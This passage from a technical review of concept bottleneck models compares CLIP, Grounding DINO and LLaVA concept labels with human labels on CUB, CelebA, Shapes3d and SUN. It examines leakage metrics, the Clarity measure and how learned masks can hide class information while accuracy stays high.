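| CUB | 312 | 75.8% | 24.4% |
| AwA2 | 85 | 90.1% | 49.0% |
| RIVAL | 18 | 95.6% | 58.9% |

The concept accuracies are hard to interpret as absolute numbers. Only about 30 of the 312 CUB attributes apply to a typical photograph, so a model that always answered "absent" would be right about 90% of the time. An accuracy of 24.4% must therefore reflect either a badly placed cutoff or a stricter way of counting. Selvaraj and colleagues raised it to 63.5% by adding a small trained layer and a few human labels, without changing CLIP. This suggests that CLIP's image encoder captures details that comparison with text does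 not reveal.

The ranking fits the account of contrastive training. Many AwA2 attributes, such as "furry" or "striped", describe the whole animal, so an encoder doesn't have to connect a colour with a particular body part. AwA2 also assigns its attributes to whole species, so a score that only follows the species can agree with the labels even when the photograph doesn't show the attribute. CLIP is probably better at attributes of a whole object or scene than at small parts, but the three datasets differ in too many ways to say by how much.

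### Human labels against vision-language labels

Debole and colleagues ran a broader comparison, first released in 2025 and published in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2026. They trained LaBo and VLG-CBM, along with a label-free model and a supervised concept predictor that learned from human labels. They also trained a simple model of their own on yes-or-no answers from LLaVA-Phi3, a small generative model that answers questions about images. On each dataset, all five used the same vocabulary, taken from the concepts that already had reference labels, so they differed in where their concept scores came from (and in some details of training).

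The three tasks were quite different:

- Shapes3d has 42 concepts for colour, size and shape, and the model must say whether the scene contains a red pill-shaped object.
- CelebA has photographs of celebrities, and the model predicts each person's recorded gender from 39 concepts such as "bangs" and "wearing lipstick".
- CUB has 200 bird species and the 112 cleaned attributes.

Before training any concept bottleneck models, Debole and colleagues checked the labels that the vision-language models produced. The table gives precision, the share of assigned labels that are correct, and then recall, the share of applicable labels that the model finds.

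| Source of labels | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

CLIP produces similarities rather than yes-or-no answers, so Debole and colleagues fitted a cutoff for each concept using some human labels from the test set, which a label-free model would not have. Grounding DINO did very well on CUB, and LLaVA-Phi3 was the best of the three models on faces. All three did badly on Shapes3d, although its concepts are simple colours and shapes. Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial scenes differ too much from the models' training images.

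### How Debole and colleagues measure concept quality

Their *concept AUC* is the AUC described above, averaged over all concepts. They report some values far below 0.5 without explaining them, which would mean that images without a concept tended to score higher than images with it. The numbers would make more sense as areas under a precision-recall curve, for which chance equals the share of images that show the concept. On Shapes3d that share averages about 12%, because five of the 42 concepts apply to each scene. It is safer to compare a model's value with the supervised model's than with 0.5.

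*LEAK* measures whether the concept scores reveal more about the class than the true concept labels do. The calculation works as follows:

1. Sort the k concepts by how strongly their human labels correlate with the class, weakest first.
2. Take the first ℓ concepts. Train one linear classifier on the model's scores for them and another on their human labels.
3. Subtract the second classifier's F1 score from the first's. (F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.) Call the difference gap(ℓ).
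4. Repeat for every ℓ from 1 to k, replace negative gaps with zero, and average.
5. Divide by Z, which is 1 minus the average F1 of the classifiers trained on human labels, so that the largest possible value is 1.

In one line,

LEAK = (1 / (k · Z)) × Σ max(gap(ℓ), 0).

Suppose there are three concepts. As concepts are added, the classifiers trained on human labels reach 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and those trained on the model's scores reach 0.8, 0.8 and 0.85. The gaps are 0.3, 0.2 and −0.05. Setting the negative gap to zero gives an average of 0.5/3, or about 0.167. The human-label classifiers average 0.667, which makes Z about 0.333, and dividing the average gap by Z gives a LEAK of 0.5. The early gaps suggest leakage because concepts that barely relate to the class should not predict it well.

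Debole and colleagues tested LEAK on simulated concepts. Random scores gave a LEAK of 0.02, and true concepts with added noise gave 0.001. When they built the scores from the class label plus noise, LEAK rose from 0.58 to 0.96 as they reduced the noise. Using a random matrix to mix the true concepts gave about 0.6, because each mixed score carried information from concepts that predict the class.

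*Disentanglement* measures whether each unit tells you about one human concept or many. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, learns to predict each human label from all the model's scores. For unit i, let P(i, j) be the share of its importance that goes to predicting human concept j. Its disentanglement is

D(i) = 1 + Σ P(i, j) · log P(i, j),

with the sum over j and the logarithm to base k, the number of concepts. The value is 1 if all of the unit's importance goes to a single concept and 0 if it is spread evenly over all k. The formula doesn't check whether that single concept is the one in the unit's name. A model with "red wing" and "white belly" swapped would score as well as a correct one.

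### Results on the three datasets

Each value below is an average over five training runs. Lower is better for LEAK, and higher is better for the others.

| Dataset | Model | Class F1 | Concept AUC | LEAK | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | Supervised | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| | LaBo | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| | Label-free | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
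| | LLaVA labels | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| CelebA | Supervised | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| | LaBo | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| | Label-free | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| | LLaVA labels | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| CUB | Supervised | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| | LaBo | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| | Label-free | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
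| | VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| | LLaVA labels | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

On Shapes3d, the label-free model detected the red pill almost as reliably as the supervised model, although its concept scores were much less accurate. The label-free model's high LEAK shows that even concepts with little relation to the red pill helped predict it. VLG-CBM and the LLaVA model had low LEAK, but they also classified poorly, and concept scores that contain little information about the class can't leak much of it.

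LaBo, the label-free model and VLG-CBM all classified slightly better than the supervised model on CelebA, although their concept AUCs were about half as high or lower. Human labels did not prevent leakage in the supervised model, which had a LEAK of 0.41, much of it from the concepts "big lips" and "bald".

The LLaVA model's LEAK of 0.99 may come from its prompt. The prompt that Debole and colleagues print gives LLaVA-Phi3 the class of the image at the start of each question. On CelebA the class is the person's gender, so the model could base its answer about lipstick or a goatee on the prompt instead of the face. The concept layer then trained on labels that already contained the answer to the task.

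Vision-language supervision succeeds most clearly on CUB, where VLG-CBM reached a concept AUC of 0.79 and a disentanglement of 0.60, far ahead of the models based on CLIP. Debole and colleagues credit the accurate labels from Grounding DINO. The label-free model had a higher class F1 than VLG-CBM (0.68 against 0.60) but a concept AUC of only 0.25, so choosing between the two by class F1 would favor the model with worse concepts.

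(LaBo's low class F1 on CUB has other causes. It was the only model without an image network already trained on CUB, and its original version used at least 2,000 concepts instead of 112.)

The good concept scores on CUB call for some caution, because the labels were cleaned up by giving every bird of a species the same attributes. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) notes that this clean-up creates its own artefacts. A model can get a perfect concept AUC by recognising the species and recalling its attributes, whether or not they are visible. The supervised model and VLG-CBM both started from a network already trained on CUB, which makes this shortcut easy.

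Grounding DINO's task may also have been easier than the table suggests. In the original VLG-CBM, it searches only for concepts listed for the image's class. If Debole and colleagues kept that rule and took the lists from the species' labels, most of the "absent" labels would have been correct automatically. In any case, the 97% precision measures agreement with species-level labels, so it does not confirm that the detector can identify which orioles have visible tails, as the test by Kazmierczak and colleagues requires.

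The shared labels probably also explain why LEAK is so low on CUB. The human labels describe each species exactly, so a classifier given enough of them can identify the bird almost perfectly. A classifier given scores predicted from a photograph can hardly do better, so most gaps are zero or negative. Across the 25 models on CUB, LEAK rose with class F1 (rank correlation 0.97). A LEAK of 0.01 is therefore weak evidence that a model's concepts are clean.

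### Newer encoders and generative models

The field still relies heavily on CLIP, which dates from 2021. Kazmierczak and colleagues list 29 systems that use concepts from pretrained models, and 28 of them use CLIP, sometimes with a language model.

SigLIP, a later vision-language encoder, seems to be somewhat better than CLIP. *CI-CBM* (2026), which builds concept bottleneck models for classes that are added in stages, replaced CLIP with SigLIP to compute the similarities that the concept layer is trained to match. Class accuracy rose, and measures of how well the units matched their names improved in most settings. One of those measures is a CLIP similarity, so it may share CLIP's errors.

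*Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) has the same problem. It grades the ten most important concepts behind each prediction by their SigLIP similarity to the image. If SigLIP also gives "black wing" a high score for every crow, the concept will get a good grade even when the wing isn't visible.

General benchmarks don't establish how well encoders detect individual concepts, because an encoder can match a whole image to a whole caption without checking each part, as the crow example showed. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) tests this kind of image-caption matching. SigLIP averaged 77.1, compared with 70.0 for a CLIP model of the same size and 76.6 for FG-CLIP, another successor to CLIP.

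Local details remain difficult for at least one newer design. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses an encoder that places images and texts in a curved space, and describes its approach as poorly suited to features such as beak shape and wing pattern. Phrases like "white undertail covert" and "white undertail feather" may have almost the same text vector, even when the difference matters for telling birds apart. With CUB's 312 attributes, a label-free model on that encoder peaked at 28.1% class accuracy, while a linear probe reached 58.7%. These figures measure classification, so they are only indirect evidence of how well the model detects concepts.

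Generative models can answer a question about one part, which seems closer to what a concept score should measure. In the study by Debole and colleagues, LLaVA-Phi3's answers had a higher concept AUC than CLIP's similarities on all three datasets: 0.37 against 0.30 on Shapes3d, 0.54 against 0.38 on CelebA, and 0.74 against 0.25 on CUB. The prompt named the class, however, so it is unclear how much of this improvement came from the image. If the prompt names a cardinal, for example, the model can answer that the bird has a red crown without using the image.

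Debole and colleagues did not test larger models such as Llama 3.2 Vision because of the computing power required. LLaVA-Phi3 is small and far behind current multimodal models, so its results probably understate what generative models can now do. Researchers could test newer models by leaving the class name out of the prompt and asking about a part that is visible in some photographs of a species and hidden in others.

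## How do equally accurate models differ in the concepts they use?

Two models can classify birds about equally well even when one relies mostly on concepts absent from the picture. Panousis and Marcos trained such a pair on CUB. One took its concept scores from CLIP and classified 76.4% of the photographs correctly. The other learned its concept scores from human labels and reached 77.5%. Both chose from the same 312 concepts and used between 11 and 14 of them for a typical photograph. But only 18% of the concepts the CLIP model used were present according to the human labels, compared with 54% for the supervised model.

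### Two sources of scores for one vocabulary

Panousis and Marcos needed datasets in which people had labelled each image separately, so that they could check a model's concepts one photograph at a time. They used CUB and SUN. SUN contains 14,340 photographs of scenes, with 102 attributes. Most of these attributes are visible properties, but a few, such as "scary" and "stressful", are closer to a viewer's reaction.

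The attribute names of each dataset served as the whole vocabulary, and the concept scores came from one of two sources:

- CLIP's similarity between the image and the attribute's name.
- A supervised concept predictor, which is a single linear layer on top of CLIP's image vector. It learns from the human labels and outputs a probability for each attribute.

Both sources start from the same image vectors, so a difference between them can't come from the image network. The experiments used two versions of CLIP, the smaller ViT-B/16 and the larger ViT-L/14.

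Before training any classifiers, Panousis and Marcos measured how well each source detects the attributes. These are the results with ViT-B/16:

| Dataset | Source of concept scores | Mean average precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | CLIP similarities | 16.3% | 0.540 |
| CUB | Supervised predictor | 61.1% | 0.882 |
| SUN | CLIP similarities | 31.8% | 0.748 |
| SUN | Supervised predictor | 73.6% | 0.953 |

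Average precision measures how near the top the images with an attribute appear when all the images are ranked by their score for that attribute. A random ranking scores roughly the share of images that have the attribute, which averages about 10% on CUB. CLIP's mean average precision of 16.3% is therefore not far above chance, and neither is its AUC of 0.540. The larger encoder did not help much, with an AUC of 0.565 on CUB and a slightly lower mean average precision of 14.9%.

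This test is easier than the one by Kazmierczak and colleagues, who compared photographs of a single species with and without a visible part. Here the images come from all 200 species, so a score could do well by being higher for species that usually have the attribute. CLIP's scores for these attribute names mostly fail at that too.

### A separate selection of concepts for each image

A reader can't make much use of an explanation with 312 terms. Panousis and Marcos therefore gave their models a mask, a list of switches that decides which concepts count for a particular image. If s is the list of concept scores, z the list of switches and W the weights of the final classifier, then

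class scores = W(z ∘ s),

where ∘ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A concept whose switch is 0 drops out of the sum.

The switches depend on the image. A learned matrix A multiplies the CLIP image vector v and gives one number per concept, φ = Av. Panousis and Marcos tried three ways of turning φ into switches while keeping most of them off:

- The ℓ₁ version applies the sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and adds a penalty on the sum of the switches.
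- The ℓ₀ version adds random noise before the sigmoid, stretches the result to the range from −0.1 to 1.1, and cuts it off at 0 and 1, so that a switch can be exactly 0. Its penalty is the expected number of nonzero switches.
- The Bernoulli version treats the sigmoid's output as the probability that a switch is on. Its penalty grows as these probabilities move away from a preset value of 1 in 10,000. Training uses random draws from a smooth approximation of an on-off switch.

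Training adjusts A and W together to reduce the classification error plus the penalty. Panousis and Marcos then fix A, count a concept as active when its switch exceeds a threshold, and retrain W for each of 17 thresholds between 0.0001 and 0.9.

The loss for A contains no concept labels, even when the concept scores come from the supervised predictor. Training will therefore favour switching on "red wing" for a brown marsh bird if that helps the final classifier recognise the species.

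### Clarity and the matched pair

The study's measure, Clarity, combines three numbers. Accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly. Sparsity here means the share of concepts that are inactive for an image. Concept precision is the share of active concepts that are present according to the human labels. Clarity is their harmonic mean:

Clarity = 3 / (1/accuracy + 1/sparsity + 1/precision).

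Clarity is a harmonic mean of three components, so it is low when any of them is low. If precision approaches zero, 1/precision grows without limit and Clarity approaches zero, whatever the other two values are.

The pair from the opening paragraph used ViT-L/14 and Bernoulli masks. For the CLIP model,

Clarity = 3 / (1/0.764 + 1/0.956 + 1/0.182) = 3 / (1.31 + 1.05 + 5.49) = 0.38,

and for the supervised model,

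Clarity = 3 / (1/0.775 + 1/0.966 + 1/0.538) = 3 / (1.29 + 1.04 + 1.86) = 0.72.

An ordinary average would have given 0.63 and 0.76, a much smaller difference.

A sparsity of 0.956 means that about 14 of the 312 concepts (4.4%) are active, and a precision of 0.182 means that two or three of those are correct. The supervised model has about 11 active concepts, of which about six are correct.

| | CLIP similarities | Supervised predictor |
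|---|---|---|
| Class accuracy | 76.4% | 77.5% |
| Active concepts per image | about 14 | about 11 |
| Correct active concepts | 2 to 3 | about 6 |
| Concept precision | 0.182 | 0.538 |
| Binary accuracy | 87.1% | 90.2% |
| Clarity | 0.38 | 0.72 |

Two models can select very different concepts for the same image. In a photograph of a Cactus Wren, people marked 34 attributes as present. The supervised model with a Bernoulli mask selected 12 concepts, six of them correct, while a CLIP model with an ℓ₀ mask selected 27, two of them correct.

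Binary accuracy, which many papers report, almost hides the difference. It covers every concept and weights a correct "present" and a correct "absent" equally. The published figures imply that a typical CUB photograph has only 31 or 32 of the 312 attributes, because many attributes are alternatives to one another. *CUB 200 2011*, the dataset's technical report, sorts them into 28 groups, such as the 15 possible belly colours. The CLIP model wrongly activates about 11 concepts and misses about 29, for a total of roughly 40 mistakes. The supervised model makes about 31. An explanation that listed no concepts would make 31 or 32 mistakes, giving it a binary accuracy of 89.9%, which is better than the CLIP model's and nearly as good as the supervised model's.

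For the same reason, *Recognizing Part Attributes with Insufficient Data* (2019) uses average precision as its main measure on CUB.

Picking concepts at random would give a precision of about 0.10. The CLIP model does somewhat better, but most of its explanation is still wrong.

Other pairs show the same pattern. With the smaller encoder and Bernoulli masks, the class accuracies were even closer, at 69.7% for the CLIP model and 69.6% for the supervised one, but their concept precisions were 0.196 and 0.527. With ℓ₀ masks and the larger encoder, the CLIP model had the highest class accuracy in the main comparison on CUB (83.2%, against 80.0% for the supervised model), but its precision was less than half as high as the supervised model's (0.153 against 0.339).

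On SUN, too, the CLIP model with a Bernoulli mask classified more scenes correctly than its supervised counterpart (62.0% against 56.4%), but its precision was lower (0.131 against 0.345). CLIP's similarities detect SUN's attributes much better than CUB's, so poor detection alone is less likely to explain the low precision on SUN.

Random variation in training is too small to explain these gaps. Panousis and Marcos trained the CLIP model with Bernoulli masks five times on CUB. With the larger encoder, the standard deviation was 0.005 for precision and 0.2 percentage points for accuracy.

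### How the mask raises accuracy

Srivastava and colleagues found that models using meaningless concepts lose much of their accuracy when each class can use only a few of them. A model that uses 14 poorly detected concepts per image does not fail in this way, because the choice of the 14 can itself carry information about the species.

Panousis and Marcos also tested simpler ways of selecting concepts. Comparing these with the learned mask shows how much the mask contributes. One keeps the 16 or 32 concepts with the highest scores. Another, for the supervised predictor, keeps every concept whose predicted probability exceeds a threshold. All the models below use ViT-L/14 on CUB.

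| Source of scores | Selection | Active concepts | Class accuracy | Concept precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 16 highest scores | 16 | 34.2% | 0.192 |
| CLIP | 32 highest scores | 32 | 43.2% | 0.171 |
| CLIP | Learned mask | about 14 | 76.4% | 0.183 |
| Supervised | Probability above 0.7 | about 10 | 46.9% | 0.767 |
| Supervised | Learned mask | about 11 | 77.5% | 0.538 |

With CLIP's scores, the learned mask raised accuracy at recognising birds by 33 points over using the 32 highest scores and by 42 points over using the 16 highest. Precision, the share of chosen concepts that were in the picture, hardly changed.

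Some of that gain may come from correcting a problem with CLIP's similarity scores. The scores are not on a common scale, so one phrase may score higher than another for nearly every photograph of a bird. Selecting the highest scores could then return much the same list each time and discard the concepts that distinguish species. A learned mask would correct this even if it carried no hidden information.

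That objection applies less to the supervised models, because their scores are probabilities trained against yes-or-no labels. In these models, the mask added almost 31 points of accuracy but lowered precision from 0.767 to 0.538. The simple threshold selects about ten concepts per image, nearly eight of them correct, while the mask selects about 11, six of them correct. Training a concept layer on human labels therefore does not prevent flexibility when a later part of the model selects concepts using only class labels.

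*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan et al., 2021) describes the same problem in feature selection. It studies systems that train a selector together with a predictor. The selector picks out the important parts of each input, and the predictor sees only those parts. On images of handwritten digits, one such system selected a single pixel per image and still classified 96.0% of the images correctly. A single pixel gives very little information about the digit, but the selector had recognised the digit from the whole image and passed the answer to the predictor through its choice of pixel.

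They also proved that the best joint solution selects at most one feature per input if the input fully determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and the penalty increases with the number of selected features.

CUB has 200 species and 312 concepts, so there are enough concepts to give each species its own. Suppose the mask switches on only "red wing" for every crow, only "white belly" for every oriole and only "hooked bill" for every auklet. The final classifier gives each concept a weight of 10 for its assigned species and 0 for the others. If a crow's score for "red wing" is 0.25, the class scores are

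crow: 10 × 0.25 = 2.5, oriole: 0, auklet: 0.

The model classifies the bird correctly and would do so for any positive score, so a linear classifier is enough to decode such a code. Its explanation is sparse, with one active concept out of 312, but completely wrong about the bird.

The trained models don't go that far. They use about 14 concepts instead of one, and the matrix A can only draw linear boundaries between species. But even a loose association between species and which concepts are selected can add a lot of information, because there are 48,516 ways to choose just two concepts from 312.

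Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, give an exact condition for avoiding the problem. Their example has two independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a label equal to their sum. A selector shows the predictor the following:

| True features | What the predictor sees | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | first feature is 1 | 2 |
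| 0 and 1 | second feature is 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | second feature is 0 | 1 |
| 0 and 0 | nothing | 0 |

Given only that the first feature is 1, the label should be equally likely to be 1 or 2. But this selector shows the first feature alone only when both features are 1, so the predictor can infer with certainty that the label is 2. The predictor gets every label right while receiving less than one feature on average.

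Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector avoids leakage if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values it reveals. Changing a hidden feature or the label must not change that probability. The masks of Panousis and Marcos do not satisfy this condition, because A selects concepts using the whole image vector. The same is true of the supervised models.

One method that does satisfy it reveals features step by step. The first choice is the same for every input, or is drawn from the same probabilities, and each later choice depends only on what has already been revealed. A bird model might check the bill first in every photograph, then use the bill's score to decide whether to check the wing. The selection could still vary between images, but it would use only information the reader can see.

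A masked concept also becomes exactly zero in the sum, which lets the final classifier detect that the concept is missing. *Hide&Seek* (2026), another method for selecting features, notes that a jointly trained selector and predictor can exploit fixed replacement values, so it blends each feature with a random value instead.

Retraining the final classifier after fixing A, as Panousis and Marcos do, can't remove such a code, because the new classifier can learn it from the same masks. Jethani and colleagues propose avoiding this by training a separate predictor on random selections, independent of the input, and then testing it on the learned selections. For a concept model, one could train the final classifier on random sets of about 14 concepts and then test it with the learned mask. If accuracy fell well below 76%, the difference would suggest how much the original classifier had relied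 on which concepts were switched on.

### Older methods with the same concepts

The learned masks are specific to this study, so Panousis and Marcos also retested three established methods. They replaced each method's usual vocabulary with the 312 CUB attributes and used the ViT-L/14 encoder. Besides the post-hoc and label-free models, they included Sparse-CBM, which Semenov and colleagues introduced in 2024. These are the results at the settings with the highest Clarity:

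| Method | Class accuracy | Sparsity over concepts | Concept precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc | 55.5% | 0.832 | 0.109 | 0.25 |
| Label-free | 70.1% | 0.962 | 0.169 | 0.35 |
| Sparse-CBM | 34.2% | 0.838 | 0.100 | 0.21 |

The post-hoc model and Sparse-CBM have a precision of almost exactly 10%, the value expected from random picks. Varying the strength and type of the post-hoc model's penalty changed its accuracy and sparsity considerably, but its precision stayed at 10% to 11%. The label-free model did better. Its default training of 1,000 steps sometimes stopped too early, so Panousis and Marcos also tried 5,000.

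These methods make their classifier weights sparse and don't choose concepts separately for each image. To compute precision, Panousis and Marcos therefore counted a concept as active if the absolute value of its weight for the predicted class times its score exceeded a threshold.

This rule can penalise a model for correctly using a concept's absence. Suppose a label-free model standardises its scores, so that below-average scores are negative. For a bird with a black belly, "white belly" might have a score of −1.5 and a weight of −2 for the correct species. Their product is +3, so the concept supports the species because the belly is not white. The rule still counts "white belly" as active, which is scored as an error because the human label is "absent". Some of the low precision in the table may come from cases like this.

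Panousis and Marcos also caution that the older methods were built for large vocabularies of automatically generated concepts, so a fixed list of 312 attributes may not suit them.

### What people made of the explanations

To test whether Clarity matches how people judge explanations, Panousis and Marcos recruited 50 participants online, without requiring any knowledge of birds. They computed eight models' explanations for each of 100 CUB photographs, which gave 800 image-explanation pairs. Each participant judged 30 pairs.

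A participant saw the photograph and the active concepts, up to 70. Each concept appeared with its contribution to the class score, in green if it supported the prediction and in red if it opposed it. The participant then judged whether the model had classified the bird correctly, on a five-point scale from "I'm almost sure it's WRONG" (−2) to "I'm almost sure it's RIGHT" (+2). A model's trust score is the average of these answers.

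Across models, trust had the following correlations with the candidate measures:

| Measure | Correlation with trust | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.97 | 0.0001 |
| Geometric mean of the three parts | 0.97 | 0.0001 |
| Precision alone | 0.94 | 0.0005 |
| Arithmetic mean of the three parts | 0.91 | 0.0016 |
| Sparsity alone | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| Accuracy alone | −0.47 | 0.24 |

The supervised models had an average trust score of 0.79, compared with −0.03 for the CLIP models. People tended to believe the supervised models' predictions, while their answers about the CLIP models averaged close to "I can't tell". The difference is well beyond what chance would produce with around 1,500 judgments.

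The ranking of the measures is much less certain, because each correlation is based on only eight models. A rough 95% interval is 0.86 to 0.996 for Clarity's correlation and 0.70 to 0.99 for that of precision alone. The models also fall into two groups, with supervised models averaging 0.56 on Clarity and CLIP models 0.25, and scores vary little within each group. Almost any measure that separates the groups would correlate strongly with trust. The study gives good evidence that people trust explanations with more correct concepts, but very little evidence that they respond to Clarity more than to precision.

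A version of Clarity that combines only precision and accuracy, without sparsity, had the same correlation with trust as the full version, 0.9749.

The study's trust score is also a narrow measure. It averages over correct and incorrect predictions, so a model scores high if its explanations persuade people that it is right, whether or not it is. There is no sign that trust rose with accuracy. The correlation was negative, but too uncertain to show that people trusted worse classifiers more. A better test would measure whether an explanation helps people tell a model's correct predictions from its mistakes.

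### Does Clarity measure what it should?

Panousis and Marcos weight the three parts equally. They tried other weights, and the correlation with trust stayed high, reaching 0.983 at best. But with eight models in two groups, many different weightings would produce a high correlation, so this result doesn't show which one is right.

They also argue that a model that fails on accuracy, sparsity or precision is uninterpretable, however well it does on the other two. They therefore reject trading these goals against one another. The usual way to do that would be with a Pareto frontier, the set of models that can't be improved on one goal without getting worse on another, from which a designer would choose according to need.

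The harmonic mean only partly follows this principle. It is near zero whenever either value is, but at moderate values a gain in one can offset a loss in the other. From the formula, a small gain in precision raises Clarity (accuracy/precision)² times as much as an equal gain in accuracy. This factor is (0.764/0.182)², or about 18, for the CLIP model and only about 2 for the supervised model.

Their own baseline shows the effect. The ordinary supervised model without a mask, which keeps concepts with a probability above 0.5, has an accuracy of 61.7%, a sparsity of 0.936 and a precision of 0.653. The published comparison gives it a Clarity of 0.63, well below the 0.72 of the masked model. But 0.63 is the harmonic mean of accuracy and precision only. With all three parts, the value is

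3 / (1/0.617 + 1/0.936 + 1/0.653) = 0.71.

If one leaves out sparsity for both models instead, both come to 0.63. So Clarity rates them as practically equal, although the masked model is 16 points more accurate and the unmasked one has clearly more reliable concepts. Someone who wants to read the explanations would probably choose the second, and a single score gives no hint that there is a choice. (The published Clarity values for the models that keep the highest scores match neither version of the formula, so it is safer to compare those models by accuracy and precision.)

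A stricter version of the principle would set a minimum for each quantity, such as a precision of at least 0.6, and reject any model that falls below one of them. The minimums would be somewhat arbitrary, but they would make it clear when a model fails.

Panousis and Marcos report each model at the threshold where its Clarity is highest. This treats all the methods alike, but it means they appear at different levels of sparsity. At their best thresholds, the CLIP model with an ℓ₁ mask has about eight active concepts, while the one with an ℓ₀ mask has about 51. Choosing a threshold this way also requires human concept labels, which someone using CLIP to avoid labelling would not have.

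Precision can be misleading for the supervised models because a concept counts as active whenever its switch is on, whatever its score. For example, the mask can switch on "red wing" when the supervised predictor gives it a probability of only 0.02. This counts as a false claim about the bird when precision is calculated, but a reader who saw the score would understand that the concept layer had found no red wing. Reporting the scores along with the selected concepts would make such cases visible.

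Precision also depends on the labels, and CUB's are noisy. *Recognizing Part Attributes with Insufficient Data* left out the back and tail attributes for this reason. Noise probably affects the two kinds of model unequally. The supervised predictor was trained and evaluated on the same kind of labels, so it could learn the annotators' habits, such as calling a rufous belly red, which CLIP could not. Label noise could therefore explain part of the gap in precision between 0.18 and 0.54, but it seems unlikely to explain most of it.

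If a model infers an oriole's long tail from the species alone and the tail happens to be in view, precision counts the concept as correct. Even perfect precision therefore would not show where in the image a concept score comes from. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* checks this using CUB's records of where 15 body parts are and whether each is visible.

Precision also ignores the exact value of a score. Debole and colleagues describe a model for CelebA that could encode the name of a basketball team in its score for "young" and use it to predict that a person is male. The score might still be high for young people and low for older ones, and precision would then not reveal the extra information.

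Precision does not account for the concepts a model leaves out. The supervised model in the matched pair includes about six of the 31 or 32 attributes present. Panousis and Marcos chose precision over a measure of completeness because a short explanation can be useful without listing everything in the picture.

### A comparison with the vocabulary held fixed

Panousis and Marcos present their results as a trade-off between flexibility and interpretability. Their experiments compare a concept layer trained on human labels with one that was not, using the same list of concept names for both. The gap in precision therefore measures the effect of weak grounding, meaning a poor connection between the concept scores and the image, rather than the effect of an open vocabulary, which none of the models had.

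Concept precision might rise if designers could choose the phrases, because they could avoid many of the concepts that CLIP detects badly. The CUB attributes came from an online tool for identifying birds, and names such as "bill shape specialized" are unlike the captions that CLIP learned from. LaBo and the label-free method normally select or filter their phrases by how CLIP responds to them, but a fixed list prevents this.

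It could also fall, because a list of several thousand phrases offers many more combinations for a mask or a classifier to exploit, and more near-synonyms that the encoder can't tell apart. To find out, researchers would have to vary the vocabulary size while keeping the source of the scores the same, and people would have to label the new concepts on each image. Panousis and Marcos suggest cheaper substitutes for those labels, such as using a generative model to remove a feature from a photograph and checking whether the score for that concept falls.

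## Why does accuracy hide the difference, and what reveals it?

The final classifier learns its weights from the scores the concept layer produces. If a score is systematically wrong, training finds weights that compensate, and accuracy stays high. Replacing the trained classifier with a fixed rule that is correct for the true concepts removes this compensation. When Schmalwasser and colleagues did this, one model's accuracy fell from nearly perfect to almost chance.

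### A classifier that cannot adapt

Suppose one of two bird species has red wings and the other doesn't, and a faulty concept layer gives "red wing" a score of 0 when the wings are red and 1 when they aren't. A correct rule for the true concepts might give the red-winged species 4 × (red wing) points and the other species always 2 points. With the faulty scores, the red-winged species gets 4 × 0 = 0 points for a red-winged bird, so the rule picks the other species. A classifier trained on the faulty scores would instead learn something like 4 − 4 × (red wing) for the red-winged species, which gives it 4 points for the same bird and classifies every bird correctly.

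The independent models of Koh and colleagues already have a final classifier that can't adapt in this way, because it learns from human concept labels rather than predicted scores. On a synthetic dataset, the classifier can be written by hand instead of trained. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, built the Elements dataset so that researchers would know exactly how its concepts relate to its classes. Schmalwasser and colleagues used its single-object images, sorted into 36 classes, and wrote down the correct rule for getting from shape, colour and texture to class.

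They kept the image network frozen and trained the concept layer in eight ways. Four used correct labels but pictures from outside the task. The other four used the task's pictures but different labels, which came from random flips, CLIP, Grounding DINO, or DINOv3, a newer image encoder that they also matched to text.

| Training data for the concept layer | Concept accuracy | Trained classifier | Fixed classifier |
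|---|---|---|---|
| Task pictures, correct labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Abstract patterns | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Task pictures, 25% of labels flipped at random | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Task pictures, CLIP labels | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Task pictures, DINOv3 labels | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
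| Task pictures, Grounding DINO labels | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The trained classifier's accuracy does not show which concept layers are faulty. With the fixed classifier, accuracy ranges from perfect down to 0.04, and guessing would give about 0.03.

Concept accuracy doesn't predict the fixed classifier's result very well either. The Grounding DINO model has a concept accuracy of 0.85 and still fails. As on CUB, most concepts are absent from any given picture, so a layer that rarely predicts that a concept is present is usually right. Grounding DINO labelled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly but had trouble detecting many of the other concepts, and the fixed rule needs the shape, colour and texture together.

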